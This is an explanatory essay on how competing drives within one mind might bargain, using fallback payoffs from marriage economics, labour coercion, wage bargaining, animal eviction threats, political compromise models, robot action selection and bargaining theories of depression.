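Del Boca and Flinn's model is probably the closest in the economics of marriage to a component's situation. Nobody leaves, nobody enforces anything, and the fallback is life in the same household after cooperation ends. Other household models keep exit as the fallback. In Ligon's model, which Lundberg and Pollak summarise, a couple adjust their shares much as Thomas and Worrall's firm and worker adjust the wage, and only when one spouse would otherwise be better off alone.

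A couple's choices can also change their future fallbacks. In *Efficiency in Marriage*, a couple must decide whether to move to a city where one spouse would earn more and the other less. Suppose they now have 100 and get 50 each. In the new city they would have 120, but he would be in a stronger bargaining position and she would end up with only 36. Both would gain if they moved and he gave her 55, but she couldn't hold him to that promise after the move, so she refuses to go. A component likewise has a reason to resist a change that could benefit every component if giving way would worsen its own fallback.

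### When someone else sets the fallback

A spouse in an uncooperative marriage at least keeps her own wages, whereas a forced labourer faces an employer who makes the alternative to working worse. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model this by letting the employer spend money on force, which they call "guns". A worker who refuses the employer's terms gets what he could earn elsewhere minus the harm from the guns. The more the employer spends, the worse the terms the worker will accept.

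A forced worker still needs a reason to work hard. The employer in the model sees the harvest but not the worker's effort, so he has to reward good harvests and either pay the worker less or punish him for bad ones.

Suppose hard work costs a labourer 2 and raises the chance of a good harvest from 50% to 90%. He works hard only if a good harvest leaves him at least 5 better off than a bad one, because 40% of 5 is 2. If he could get 10 elsewhere, the landlord must pay him 12.5 after a good harvest and 7.5 after a bad one. If guns reduce his alternative to 2, the landlord can pay him 4.5 after a good harvest and impose a punishment equivalent to losing 0.5 after a bad one. The landlord's average wage bill falls from 12 to about 4, but the labourer is still 5 better off after a good harvest than after a bad one.

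The labourer is much worse off because his fallback is lower, but he keeps some influence because only he can supply the effort. This influence is limited. To get that effort, the landlord must make good harvests more rewarding for him than bad ones, but can do so partly by making bad harvests more painful.

Force and effort also reinforce each other in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. If a labourer is paid only after good harvests, lowering his fallback by 1 lowers that wage by 1. This saves the landlord 0.9 on average if nine harvests in ten are good, and 0.5 if half are. Effort makes good harvests more likely, so the landlord has more reason to use force on workers from whom he expects more effort. Workers with better alternatives suffer less coercion because they exert less effort in equilibrium, which makes force less profitable.

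This model is troubling when applied to a drive because the stronger party chooses v. Ben could obstruct Ada to make her worse off after a breach, but the landlord uses force before any agreement, to get a better one. If fear could weaken hunger in advance, hunger would have to bargain from that weaker position.

### Holding out instead of quitting

Free workers can leave, but when they bargain over pay they may threaten delay instead. Hall and Milgrom (2008), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, argue that once an employer and a job-seeker have found each other and both stand to gain, neither would really walk away over the wage. Both can credibly threaten to delay agreement, the job-seeker by holding out for a better offer. The wage therefore depends mainly on how much a delay would cost each of them.

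Suppose a worker would produce 100 a day and being unemployed is worth 60 a day to him. If unemployment is the disagreement point and the employer's alternative is zero, they split the gain of 40 evenly and the wage is 80. In a recession, unemployment might be worth only 30, and the wage would fall to 65.

Now suppose they bargain by delaying. Each day without agreement is worth 50 to the worker and costs the employer 10 in idle equipment. Together they have 40 on such a day, compared with 100 once he starts work. They split the gain of 60, so the worker gets 50 plus 30, again 80. If a recession makes jobs harder to find but does not change what a day of delay costs either side, the wage stays at 80. In Hall and Milgrom's full model, the job may also disappear while the two are still bargaining, so unemployment has a small effect on the wage.

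Jäger, Schoefer, Young and Zweimüller (2020), in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, used four large changes to Austrian unemployment benefits to test whether wages depend on what workers would get without a job. In a standard Nash bargain with unemployment as the fallback, an extra dollar of benefit should raise wages by 24 to 48 cents. They estimated a rise of less than one cent and ruled out a rise above three cents. Wages were just as unresponsive among low earners, people likely to face long spells without work, and even people recently hired from unemployment.

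These results are strong evidence against using unemployment as v for Austrian workers, but they do not show that the threat of delay takes its place. Hall and Milgrom's account fits them only if workers would not draw the benefit while holding out. Otherwise, a higher benefit would make delay easier and raise the wage. Firms might also set wages by fixed scales, with little individual bargaining. Or the relevant exit might be another job, which would explain why Macis found that Italian wages responded to unemployment. An exit may not be the fallback that matters, even when it is possible and a government publishes its value.

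### Fish that stay small to avoid eviction

Animals cannot make enforceable contracts, so biologists have also had to ask what keeps one member of a group from taking everything. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* (Cant, 2010) reviews the evidence for threats to attack, to leave or to evict a partner.

Cant describes two animals that share the benefits of living together, measured by how well each reproduces. Each would do better to end the relationship if its share fell below what it would get alone. Suppose they share a total of 1, and the stronger animal would get 0.2 alone and the weaker one 0.3. The stronger can push the weaker down to just above 0.3 and keep almost 0.7. If it takes slightly more, the weaker animal leaves and the stronger falls from about 0.7 to 0.2. He calls this a "cliff-edge". An animal in this position should push its partner close to the edge but never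 over it, so an effective threat may never be visible in ordinary life, and researchers have to disturb the arrangement to find one.

Wong and colleagues did this with a small fish, the coral-dwelling goby *Paragobiodon xanthosomus*. These gobies live in groups in which the largest fish breed and the others wait their turn in order of size. Each is clearly smaller than the one above it. Lower-ranking fish might just get less food, or they might keep themselves small so that the fish above tolerate them.

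In the first experiment, the researchers paired gobies of different sizes in a laboratory. The bigger fish let the smaller one stay when the size gap was large, but drove it out when the gap was narrower than any the researchers had seen in natural groups. The bigger fish had good reason to do this, because those with the largest companions were often evicted themselves.

The second experiment used whole groups in aquariums. Lower-ranking fish stopped feeding as they approached the size at which the fish ranked above them would be likely to evict them. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that the threat of eviction limits growth, even though people rarely see evictions in the wild.

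The threat of eviction works so well because an evicted goby has almost no alternative. Biologists have not seen adults of these species move between existing groups, and a fish that has grown too big cannot easily shrink again. Here the stronger fish imposes exit as a punishment, and the weaker one goes hungry to avoid it.

In banded mongooses, eviction has much less effect. Dominant females drive others out of the group to limit the number that breed, but there is no evidence that subordinates hold back from breeding to avoid this. Evicted females can often return, and dominant females sometimes evict those that have not bred. Eviction is painful, but it does badly on the third test because it depends too little on how a female behaves.

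### Do animals get better treatment by threatening to leave?

Threats to leave work best where there are plenty of other partners. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, their clients, but they prefer to eat the client's tissue. In laboratory experiments, researchers replaced the clients with plastic plates of food and took some plates away when the cleaner ate its preferred food. The cleaners quickly learned to behave better with plates that were taken away than with plates that stayed.

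In many birds, mammals and insects, subordinates help a dominant pair to raise young. According to one family of theories, the dominants let subordinates have some young of their own so that they will not leave. Cant finds little support for this. In two experiments, one on a social bee and one on a cichlid fish, changing the subordinates' opportunities elsewhere had no detectable effect on how the group shared reproduction. When experimenters reduced the share of young that subordinate males fathered, the males did not leave. Many subordinates do better by waiting to inherit a breeding place, especially if there is nowhere else to breed. In many species, dominants even put considerable effort into driving subordinates out.

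Outside options can still affect other terms of the relationship. In another experiment on cichlids, helpers did less work when researchers gave them a chance to breed independently. Cant also stresses that there have been few experiments, so the case against departure threats in these species rests more on a lack of evidence than on a firm result.

### Attacking as a substitute for leaving

Cant's third threat, attack, bears most directly on components because it does not require anyone to leave. Cant considers the decision to attack equivalent to an outside option if the attack kills the victim, injures it permanently or causes some other sudden and lasting loss. Such an attack ends the old relationship as surely as leaving would, so the threat of it can deter a greedy partner in the same way. Most aggression within a group is not equivalent to leaving, because animals that push and snap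 at each other and then carry on living together are still bargaining.

A dominant female marmoset or meerkat sometimes kills a subordinate's young, but this is rare because the threat is usually enough to stop subordinates from breeding. A threat against eggs should deter insects less, because a worker can replace a lost egg with little effort. Workers lay eggs even in colonies where others destroy almost all of them, although across ten species of wasps and bees they laid fewer where the destruction was more efficient.

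Some attacks depend on help. In the ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, the dominant female marks a challenger with a chemical, and other workers then hold the challenger down. This is an effective deterrent, but it fails the first test as a substitute for exit because the dominant female would lose it if the workers stopped responding. Killing a rival's young passes that test if the attacker can do it alone.

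Cant also doubts that animals often make threats they would not want to carry out, since they probably find it hard to commit themselves as Schelling's union leaders do. Animals usually evict or attack others because doing so benefits them, either immediately or later. If drives resemble animals in this respect, we should look for threats that a drive would carry out for its own sake, such as taking food when it gets the chance.

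### A body and a life of one's own

Spouses, labourers and gobies can all end up with very poor fallbacks, often because of someone else, but what is left still belongs to them. A wife in an uncooperative marriage can spend her own wages and decide when to go to bed. A labourer feels his own hunger and tiredness, whatever the landlord does to him. A goby driven off its coral may soon die, but until then it controls where it swims. Researchers can therefore study the fallback separately from the bargain, by looking at wages or putting a fish in a tank with a larger one.

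Spouses also have a choice before they marry. In their chapter, Lundberg and Pollak consider couples who can make binding agreements before marriage about how much the husband will give the wife. If the state starts paying an allowance to wives instead of husbands, new couples will agree that he gives her that much less. If couples cannot make such agreements, fewer men may marry because the terms are worse for husbands. Hunger never decided whether to join the rabbit, so it could not refuse bad terms at the start.

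The difference between a member of a group and a drive within one animal is greatest for attacks. A meerkat that kills a rival's young still has its own healthy body, whereas a drive that permanently damaged another part of its animal would remain in the damaged animal.

Spouses who stop cooperating can still act separately, which an animal's drives may not be able to do. The wife can still buy the children's shoes and the husband can still mend the roof, because each controls their own body. A rabbit's hunger and fear share the same legs, so what either would get after a deal failed depends on which of them controls the legs, and for how long.

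## Can a drive's seizure of behaviour serve as its outside option?

A dieter who has eaten lightly for two weeks may finish a whole cake in one evening. During the binge, hunger fully controls the dieter's behaviour without the agreement of any other drive. Of the substitutes for leaving, seizing control most closely resembles something economists have already modelled, which is the competition between two political parties to govern a country that neither can leave.

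In *A Theory of Political Compromise*, Dixit, Grossman and Gul (1998) imagined two parties that divide a fixed pie in every period, forever. The party in power decides the division and could take everything. Power moves between the parties at random, with odds that depend on each party's current strength. Any compromise must be self-enforcing, as the farmers' was.

### Control in place of the harvest

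We can make the farmers' example about control by changing only the prize. Hunger and fear share a rabbit's body, and each hour one of them, chosen at random with equal probability, has control. The drive in control can use the whole hour or leave part of it to the other. A share c of the hour is worth √c to either drive.

If their deal fails, each drive takes the whole hour whenever it has control. It then gets 1 in half of the hours and 0 in the rest, so v is 0.5. Hunger therefore has a fallback worth half of the best possible payoff, although it never leaves the rabbit. Equal sharing is worth 0.707 an hour and, by the same formula as before, can be sustained if δ is at least 0.586. As with the farmers, 0.5 is also each drive's minmax payoff, and the threat to take the whole hour is credible.

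A drive's v in this example is its chance of having control. If hunger has control 80% of the time, its v is 0.8. That is more than the 0.707 it would get from equal sharing, so it would not accept equal shares, however patient it was.

Hunger would still accept an uneven deal, because without a deal it gets nothing in a fifth of the hours. With δ = 0.9, a constant share c is enough for hunger if √c is at least 0.1 + 0.9·0.8 = 0.82, which means about 67% of every hour. Fear, whose v is only 0.2, needs √(1−c) to be at least 0.28, or about 8% of every hour. Any constant split that gives fear between 8% and 33% would therefore hold. Even 33% is less than an equal share, but it is worth 0.57 an hour to fear, almost three times its fallback.

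### How long control lasts

So far, who has control each hour has been random and independent of who had it before. But parties usually stay in office for a while, and a rabbit that is feeding now will probably still be feeding in a minute. Dixit and colleagues allow for this by letting the chance of holding power next depend on the current state of politics.

Suppose that the drive in control has a 90% chance of keeping it for the next hour. Hunger and fear still each control half the hours in the long run, but their turns now last ten hours on average. A drive that breaks the deal at the start of a turn can expect full control for some time before the other can respond. With δ = 0.8, breaking the deal is worth 0.78 on average, against 0.60 when chance decides control independently each hour. Equal sharing now needs δ of at least 0.876. Whether a deal can hold therefore depends on how control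 is spread over time, as well as on each drive's total share.

In *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), the published version of the work, the ruling party's share depends on its current strength and on whether it has been stronger at any point since it last came to power. Suppose that at noon hunger is so likely to keep control that it won't accept less than 80% of each hour. By two o'clock its hold has weakened, and 65% would be enough to keep it from breaking the deal. It still gets 80%, because the promise of good terms later was part of why it compromised at noon. Similar reasoning explains why Thomas and Worrall's wages stay fixed until one side is about to leave.

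This predicts that if two rabbits are equally hungry now, the one that was hungrier an hour ago should spend more time feeding, provided that no other drive has taken control since. Such a difference would be weak evidence of bargaining, though, because it would also appear in animals that are merely slow to change their behaviour.

The model's second surprising result is that supermajority rules, which constitutions use to limit what a governing party can do, can lead to less compromise. A cap on what a drive can take illustrates how this might happen. If a reflex always reserves 10% of every hour for whichever drive is not in control, a failed deal gives each drive √0.9 in half of the hours and √0.1 in the others, so v rises from 0.5 to 0.63. The cap slightly lowers the payoff from taking as much as possible, but it raises the payoff from a failed deal by much more. Because this protection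 leaves the drives with less need for a deal, equal sharing now requires δ of at least 0.764.

### What does a drive get while another has control?

Voters decide when a government changes, whatever the parties have promised each other. To find v for a real drive, we need to know what in an animal determines when control passes from one drive to another, as voters do for governments. We also need to know what the drive gets while it is not in control, which we set at zero in the example. Existing accounts of how drives gain control differ on both points.

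In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004), environmental cues take the place of the voters. An addict in the "cold" mode considers all her options and their consequences, including how her choices today will affect her later cravings. A cue, such as passing a familiar bar, may switch her into the "hot" mode, in which she always takes the drug, whatever she prefers. The more she has used the drug, the more sensitive she becomes to cues.

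The hot mode has no interests of its own, even though it seems to take over behaviour completely. Bernheim and Rangel treat addicts' drug use as frequently a mistake that a single person makes against her own preferences. The craving has nothing to gain or lose from being in control, so there is no party to whom v could belong. *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior* supplies one by splitting the person into a hot self and a cold self with potentially conflicting preferences. A cue gives the hot self more weight in the decision, as when a picture of a starving child makes someone want to donate. Because the hot self has preferences, the cold self's actions can make it better or worse off, so it could have a payoff even when it has little influence.

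Ainslie and Monterosso, in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, explain changes of control by the passage of time. They cite experiments in which people and animals value a delayed reward at roughly its full value divided by (1 + kD), where D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day, a binge is worth 40 on the evening it is available, and sticking to the diet brings a reward worth 100 two days later. A week before that evening, the binge is worth 40/8 = 5 and the diet 100/10 = 10, so the dieter plans to resist. When the evening comes, the binge is worth 40 and the diet only about 33, so she gives in.

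Each reward supports its own interest, by which Ainslie and Monterosso mean the processes a person has learned for obtaining that reward. The interests are in a state of "limited warfare", because whichever is dominant now must protect itself against those that will be dominant later. While an interest is out of power, its reward does not come, much as in the rabbit example. But according to a review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will*, interests compete to be selected and therefore to survive, so one that never got its way would presumably disappear, along with its fallback.

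Ainslie and Monterosso also describe a truce. A dieter who knows herself well treats tonight's choice as a sign of what she will do on later evenings. Suppose she faces the same temptation once a week for five weeks and expects to go on as she begins. By bingeing tonight she gains 6.7, the difference between 40 and 33.3. But tonight's self values the four later diet rewards at 23.3 and the four later binges at only 10.9, so she loses 12.4 by giving up the diet, and resisting is worth more over the whole series. In an experiment by Kirby and Guastello, students were more willing to wait for a larger reward when they made a single choice covering all five weeks than when they chose again each week.

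This has the form of a participation constraint, with the series of later binges as the fallback. Ainslie and Monterosso acknowledge that future selves cannot punish earlier ones, but the prospect that future selves will also give in serves as a threat. The farmers' threat works similarly. Ainslie and Monterosso illustrate the role of doubt with a smoker trying to quit. If an angel told her she was certain to smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, or certain never to smoke again, she would have no reason to refuse a cigarette today.

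This truce, though, is between the dieter's selves at different times, not between her hunger and her wish to be slim. The calculation gives a fallback to tonight's self, who chooses once, but not to her hunger, which is affected by the results all week.

In one account from robotics, the parties do last. Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, gave a robot several goals, each with its own learning program, which he calls an agent. In every situation, each agent proposes an action with a bid, and the robot does exactly what the highest bidder proposes. The bid is the loss the agent has learned to expect when the robot takes another agent's action. It equals the reward the agent predicts from its own action minus the reward it actually gets from the other's.

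Here is how a rabbit might work on this principle, with invented rewards.

| Situation and behaviour | Hunger gets | Fear gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fox in sight, rabbit feeds | 6 | 0 |
| Fox in sight, rabbit hides | 0 | 10 |
| No fox, rabbit feeds | 8 | 5 |
| No fox, rabbit hides | 0 | 10 |

With a fox in sight, hunger would lose 6 if the rabbit hid and fear would lose 10 if the rabbit fed, so fear wins and the rabbit hides. With no fox, hunger would lose 8 and fear only 5, so the rabbit feeds. If the two situations are equally common, hunger gets 4 on average and fear gets 7.5.

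Fear gets 5 even when hunger has control, because feeding is fairly safe when no fox is about. A drive can therefore benefit without being in control. Humphrys points out that an agent need not compete for control when another agent happens to want something that suits it.

These averages could serve as v in a bargain. Suppose that the rabbit could also graze beside its burrow, which gives hunger 3 and fear 8 with a fox in sight, and hunger 7 and fear 9 without one. If it always did this, hunger would average 5 and fear 8.5, so both would be better off. Fear has the stronger incentive to break this deal. It could gain 2 by hiding as soon as a fox appeared, but would then lose 1 in every later period, so the deal holds if δ is at least two-thirds. The scheme in Humphrys's robot provides the fallback, but it would never produce this compromise, because each agent proposes only its favourite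 action and has no information about the other agents.

The fallback can also depend on which agent happens to start in control. In one example from Humphrys's *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (1996), the first of three agents loses 3 when the second has control, the second loses 9 when the third has control, and nobody loses anything otherwise. If the second agent starts in control, the first learns to bid 3, takes over and keeps control. If the third starts, the second learns to bid 9 and takes over, and the first can never outbid it, so it loses 3 each time. Humphrys presents the competition as part of a decentralised model of mind.

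In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) found mathematically that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible decision-making system can contain selfish agents in conflict with one another, even if natural selection acts only on the whole animal. This makes competing drives more plausible. It also affects how we should think about v, because if selection shaped the whole system, it shaped what each agent gets when it loses. A hunger that did very badly when it wasn't in control would do so because that arrangement served the animal.

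### Using one turn to prevent the next

The control version of the farmers' example assumed that neither drive could affect its chance of being in control. Ainslie and Monterosso give many examples in which a drive can. A person who currently wants to eat less can check into a clinic or have gastric bypass surgery. Less drastically, she can buy only healthy food, so that a late-night binge would require a trip to the shops. Similarly, some pigeons that reliably choose a small, immediate portion of food over a larger, later one will peck a key that removes the small portion from the choice, if the key is available early enough.

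If restraint can reduce hunger's chance of control from 50% to 20%, hunger's v falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and restraint's rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Restraint would now reject equal sharing, which both might have accepted before. Like the landlord with guns, restraint gets better terms by reducing what the other side can expect without an agreement.

A reader's comment on the blog post *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* suggests that drives with long horizons have an advantage over short-sighted ones. The morning after a party, a person's wish to be productive has a reason to weaken her wish to drink, which gives too little weight to the future to resist. The commenter concedes that many people go on drinking for years, perhaps because the wish to drink is not entirely short-sighted and because advertising and friends keep reviving it. A drive with δ near zero is also hard to bargain with,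 because it will take everything whenever it has control, whatever the other drives promise it for later.

Could each side agree not to make itself too powerful? Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, considers a ruler and an opposition with no outside enforcer. The ruler divides the country's wealth and can sometimes increase her power, meaning her probability of winning a fight, up to some physical limit. The opposition can sometimes fight, and may want to before she becomes too strong.

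If the physical limit is extremely high or low, the ruler cannot credibly promise to hold back, and power sharing is impossible. Between these extremes, she can stop at some lower level because the opposition would fight if she went beyond it. Mutual suspicion may still cause a war that both sides could have avoided. But the loser of a war in Luo's model never gets anything again, whereas hunger returns the next day even after a crushing defeat. A drive that always returns loses less from a defeat, but it also cannot threaten its rivals with a fight that would settle the conflict for good.

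### Does a takeover depend on how the drive was treated?

Seizing control does well on most of the four tests. A drive that has control can take everything without help, although one that doesn't may have to wait its turn. Once the drive has a goal of its own, its payoff can be defined from how often it has control and what it gets the rest of the time. The threat is also more credible than Ben's threat to obstruct Ada, which reduced his own payoff by 8 a day, because hunger loses nothing by making the agent eat its fill when hunger has control.

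The difficulty is that a drive may ignore past treatment once it takes over. In Dixit and colleagues' model, power changes hands by chance, regardless of how the parties have treated each other. They still have a reason to share, because the party that gains power can share if its rival shared before and take everything otherwise. A drive would have to respond to past treatment in the same way. If the agent eats until it is full whenever hunger has control, whether or not fear left hunger any time yesterday, fear gains nothing by sharing.

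Many takeovers seem to be of this indiscriminate kind. Bernheim and Rangel's addict always takes the drug in the hot mode. In Humphrys's scheme, hunger is part of the situation that the agents observe, and the food agent should bid more the hungrier the robot is. An empty stomach raises the bid equally whether fear kept the animal in its burrow or snow covered the grass. Experiments on hungry and thirsty mice can help show how drives take control, but a bodily need can produce a takeover just by growing strong enough, without any memory of a deal.

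A takeover can still improve a drive's treatment if other components adjust to how likely it is. Bernheim and Rangel assume that addicts understand and manage their weaknesses. Suppose that restraint normally controls a dieter's behaviour and sets the share of the day left for eating. Restraint's utility is the square root of the remaining share, or zero on a day when she binges. The less time restraint leaves for eating, the more often she binges.

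| Share of the day left for eating | Chance of a binge on any day | Restraint's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 5% | 0.74 |

The best policy for restraint is to leave 0.3 for eating, even though there is no agreement with hunger and hunger has no memory. If the chance of a binge were 25% regardless of how much restraint left, the best amount to leave would be zero. The body therefore doesn't need to distinguish scarcity caused by restraint from scarcity caused by winter, as long as leaving more for eating makes a binge less likely.

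The reply succeeds, but v no longer determines hunger's share. What hunger gets from a binge does not appear in the table. Its share depends on how much restraint loses in a binge and how far extra food reduces the risk. If restraint still got 0.7 on the day of a binge, it would do best to leave hunger 0.2 instead of 0.3, even if hunger got just as much from the binge. Hunger influences restraint without bargaining, as a river influences people who build flood defences.

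Adjustment does not always favour the drive that takes over, either. Eating makes a binge less likely the next day, so the threat of a binge brings hunger better terms. But experience with a drug makes an addict more sensitive to cues. Partly satisfying a craving may therefore lead to more takeovers later, so the best response to the threat may be to allow nothing and stay away from the bar, which leaves the craving with worse terms.

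The blog post on sub-agents describes a case closer to retaliation. Bob is a vegan who also wants to be a good family member, and his family serves him chicken at Christmas. Whichever preference loses, Bob feels guilty, and the guilt keeps that preference in his mind until he makes amends. He might donate to an animal charity if he ate the chicken, or be especially grateful to his family if he refused it. Losing thus gives a preference more influence next time, as the test requires. But the example is only a thought experiment, and the post allows that a preference may instead lose power after a conflict, as it would if Bob decided that his disappointing family was never worth pleasing.

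## Can a part of the mind bargain by withholding effort?

A drive that does not control behaviour may still supply something that the controlling drive needs. A student's ambition can keep her at her desk for ten hours, but it gains little if the rest of her mind gives the work no energy or attention. If a neglected component can cut its contribution, the others gain less by neglecting it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's labourer kept some influence over his landlord because he too could withhold effort.

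### What a strike does to the deal

Suppose that two drives, A and B, are equally likely to be in control each hour, that they have the same payoffs as the rabbit's hunger and fear, and that δ is 0.5. Equal sharing then fails, as it did with the farmers, and the best steady deal gives the drive in control 0.64 of the hour.

Now let each drive also supply energy that the other uses. After a breach, each withholds it whenever the other has control, so there is only 0.6 to take in an hour instead of 1. The fallback payoff falls from 0.5 to

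v = ½√0.6 = 0.387,

and the least patience at which equal sharing survives falls from 0.586 to 0.293/(1−0.387) = 0.478. Equal sharing therefore holds at δ = 0.5. Each drive averages 0.707 an hour instead of 0.700, and neither has to withhold anything while the deal lasts.

The gain is small because both drives have the same threat. If only B can withhold, A's fallback is 0.387 but B's is still 0.5. Write a for the share that A keeps when A has control, and b for the share that B keeps when B has control. The participation constraints are

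¾√a + ¼√(1−b) ≥ 0.694 for A, and

¾√b + ¼√(1−a) ≥ 0.75 for B.

One split that barely meets both requirements gives A 0.51 and B 0.588. B now averages 0.733 an hour and A averages 0.678, so B, the drive that can withhold effort, does better.

B gains an advantage from a strike only if it can target A's hours alone. If B can only drain energy from the whole animal, its own hours also shrink to 0.6 after a breach. Both drives then have a fallback of 0.387 and can share equally, and B gains no more from its threat than A does.

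In the aimed version, B's fallback stayed at 0.5 because B still had its turns in control. Suppose instead that A always has control. If the deal fails, B gets nothing and A gets √0.6, or 0.775, in every hour. A is willing to leave B a share s as long as √(1−s) is at least (1−δ) + 0.775δ. Withholding therefore raises the most A will give to 21% of each hour if δ is 0.5, and to 36% if δ is 0.9. It doesn't raise the least B will accept, though. B has nothing to fall back on, so it would accept even 1%.

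So withholding effort changes the v of the component on the other side. It cannot supply a component's own v, which is what we wanted a substitute for exit to do.

### Burnout as a loss of credit

Salamon (2024), in *Ayn Rand’s model of “living money”; and an upside of burnout*, proposes something similar for minds, which she calls a toy model. A person's conscious planner spends willpower to get the rest of the mind to do things it sees no point in, and earns willpower back when its plans turn out to nourish the rest of the mind. For example, disappointing first dates use up willpower, and a good long-term relationship more than restores it. Burnout happens when the planner has run out of willpower and the rest of the mind no longer follows its suggestions.

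This is closer to a bank that stops lending than to a strike or a bargain, and Salamon does not describe it as either of those. A striking worker refuses work to get better terms, while a bank refuses a loan because it doubts the borrower will repay, whether or not the refusal changes the borrower's behaviour. The refusal can still discipline the planner, because the planner needs the credit.

How well the rest of the mind can bargain by withholding effort depends on what it responds to. In Salamon's account it responds to poor results, and poor treatment is only one cause of those. Suppose that the planner starts with 10 units of willpower, that each date uses 1, and that one date in ten leads to a relationship that restores 15. The planner gains half a unit per date on average, yet there is a 35% chance that the first ten dates all fail and leave it with nothing. Salamon allows for this,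 since a planner can run out by making bad bets in good faith as well as by forgetting that it is betting at all. The planner still has a reason to treat the rest of the mind well, provided that doing so makes good results more likely.

The model also implies a fallback for the rest of the mind, meaning everything except the planner. Salamon writes that the "bottom-up" process in us, left to itself, does many sensible things, such as going for a walk when restless and eating when hungry. Its v would be the value of a life run that way, without long-term plans. We could try to estimate this by watching what burnt-out people still do willingly. But it would be a single payoff for the whole group, and we could not divide it among hunger, curiosity and the wish for company without knowing how they interact.

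Salamon offers the model as a metaphor that has helped at least a couple of people, and it has no experimental support of its own. Research on depression comes closer to testing it, although that research concerns bargains between people.

### Depression as a strike

Hagen (2003), in *The Bargaining Model of Depression*, suggests that major depression may work somewhat like a labour strike, though most mental health professionals regard it as an illness. When other people benefit from a person's efforts but she does not, and she cannot leave, she can still lose interest in almost everything. This puts the benefits she provides at risk until the others agree to better terms. The theory does not require her to plan this.

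Hagen applied the idea to parents in an earlier paper, *Depression as bargaining* (2002). A mother who gets too little help with a new baby cannot easily find another father for it, but the father cannot easily replace her either, so he has a lot to lose if she does less.

A strike can also show that a complaint is genuine, because someone who is already getting little loses less by striking. Suppose Clara gets 2 a week from what she and her family do together, and Dora gets 10 from what she does with hers. Extra help would be worth 20 to either woman, but each family will give it only after four weeks of withdrawal. Clara would lose 8 to gain 20, while Dora would lose 40, so only Clara would withdraw. Either woman could say she was desperate, but Clara's withdrawal gives her family good reason to believe her.

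Gaffney, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Depression and suicidality as evolved credible signals of need in social conflicts*, argue that such signals matter most when people cannot change partners, disagree about who should do what, and cannot check how badly off someone is. If everyone trusts each other, crying or asking should be enough.

### How good is the evidence?

In the parents study, Hagen surveyed 240 parents of babies between 3 and 32 weeks old, mostly recruited through websites. If depression is a bargaining tactic, one parent's depression should go with extra childcare by the other. Fathers' depression correlated with extra childcare by mothers at 0.35 among 49 couples. Mothers' depression correlated with extra childcare by fathers at 0.42, but only after Hagen excluded the many fathers who reported no change. Only 16 couples remained, and the result fell just short of statistical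 significance. Depression had no significant association with extra cooking, shopping or other housework by the partner.

Even a stronger correlation would not show that anyone had renegotiated. If a father breaks his leg, the mother will probably do more of the childcare, because someone has to look after the baby. Her extra help should end when he recovers if she was merely covering for him, but it could continue if he had won better terms. Hagen surveyed the parents only once and could not check whether extra help continued after recovery.

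Hagen also predicted that mothers who felt less free to end an unplanned or unwanted pregnancy would be more depressed. This held among 23 mothers who thought an abortion would have done some damage to their marriage, but not the greatest possible damage. The 22 who expected the greatest damage were no more depressed than the others. Hagen suggests that these women had little chance of bargaining successfully. That is possible, but he proposed this explanation after seeing the result. Contrary to another prediction, the expected disapproval of parents and friends was not significantly related to depression.

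Gaffney and colleagues ran an experiment, which is better suited to showing cause and effect. Each of their 1,240 online participants read one of four stories about a young woman who asked for help but had a motive to lie. In one, the participant is a parent whose 13-year-old daughter says the parent's new partner has hit her. The daughter has always resented the relationship, and there is no other evidence. Participants said how much they believed the young woman and how likely they were to help. They then read a second passage, chosen at random, in which she repeated her request, cried, showed signs of depression such as fatigue and falling grades, or showed still more serious distress.

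Signs of depression raised the stated likelihood of helping by 16 points more than a repeated request did, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers attribute 74% of that effect to greater belief in the young woman's story. In two of the stories, crying was only slightly more effective than words. In a pilot study, symptoms of schizophrenia sharply reduced both belief and willingness to help, so participants were not responding to just any sign of mental illness.

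Other results fit less well. Severe depression was hardly more persuasive than mild depression, although it should have been the more credible signal. The researchers suggest that the two differed too little, with grades falling to Cs instead of Bs, for example. The signals had little effect on Indian participants, who read a story about an arranged marriage. Of those who read about depression, 31% thought the young woman was mentally ill, compared with 13% of those who read only a repeated request. Hagen himself points out in PsyPost's *Study suggests depressive symptoms help victims of adversity elicit support from others* (2022) that participants never had to give the time and effort that real help requires.

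Many studies have also found that depression drives other people away. Gaffney and colleagues expect this, because a strike is unpleasant for the people it affects. But if both help and rejection count in favour of the theory, neither tests it well. Published criticism of the theory includes *Are depression and suicidality evolved signals? Evidently, no*. Washington State University's page *Depression and other mental health issues in evolutionary perspective* lists this paper with a 2023 reply from Gaffney and colleagues and their exploratory 2025 study of how children in Utila, Honduras, signal need.

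A more indirect test concerns why women are about twice as likely as men to be depressed. Hagen and Rosenström (2016), in *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model*, reasoned that strong people can get better treatment through anger, while weaker people have to withhold something instead. In a national survey of 4,192 American adults, they estimated that differences in grip strength accounted for 63% of the sex difference in depression, but the margin of error was very wide, from 10% to 150%. The effect of strength was no longer significant after they adjusted for physical health. Stronger women were also more likely to have suicidal thoughts, the opposite of what they had predicted.

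*Strength is negatively associated with depression* (Smith, Rosenström and Hagen, 2022) repeated the analysis on the next round of the survey and found 39%, with a range from 5% to 77%. I give these results little weight here. Neither survey measured conflict, so they cannot show that anyone was bargaining, and poor health or some other disadvantage could make people both weaker and more depressed.

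Laboratory studies use the ultimatum game to test whether people will refuse a bad deal. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. According to *From antidepressants and psychotherapy to oxytocin, vagus nerve stimulation, ketamine and psychedelics*, depressed patients reject more unfair offers than healthy people do. We would expect this from someone on strike, but the patients may simply find unfairness more upsetting.

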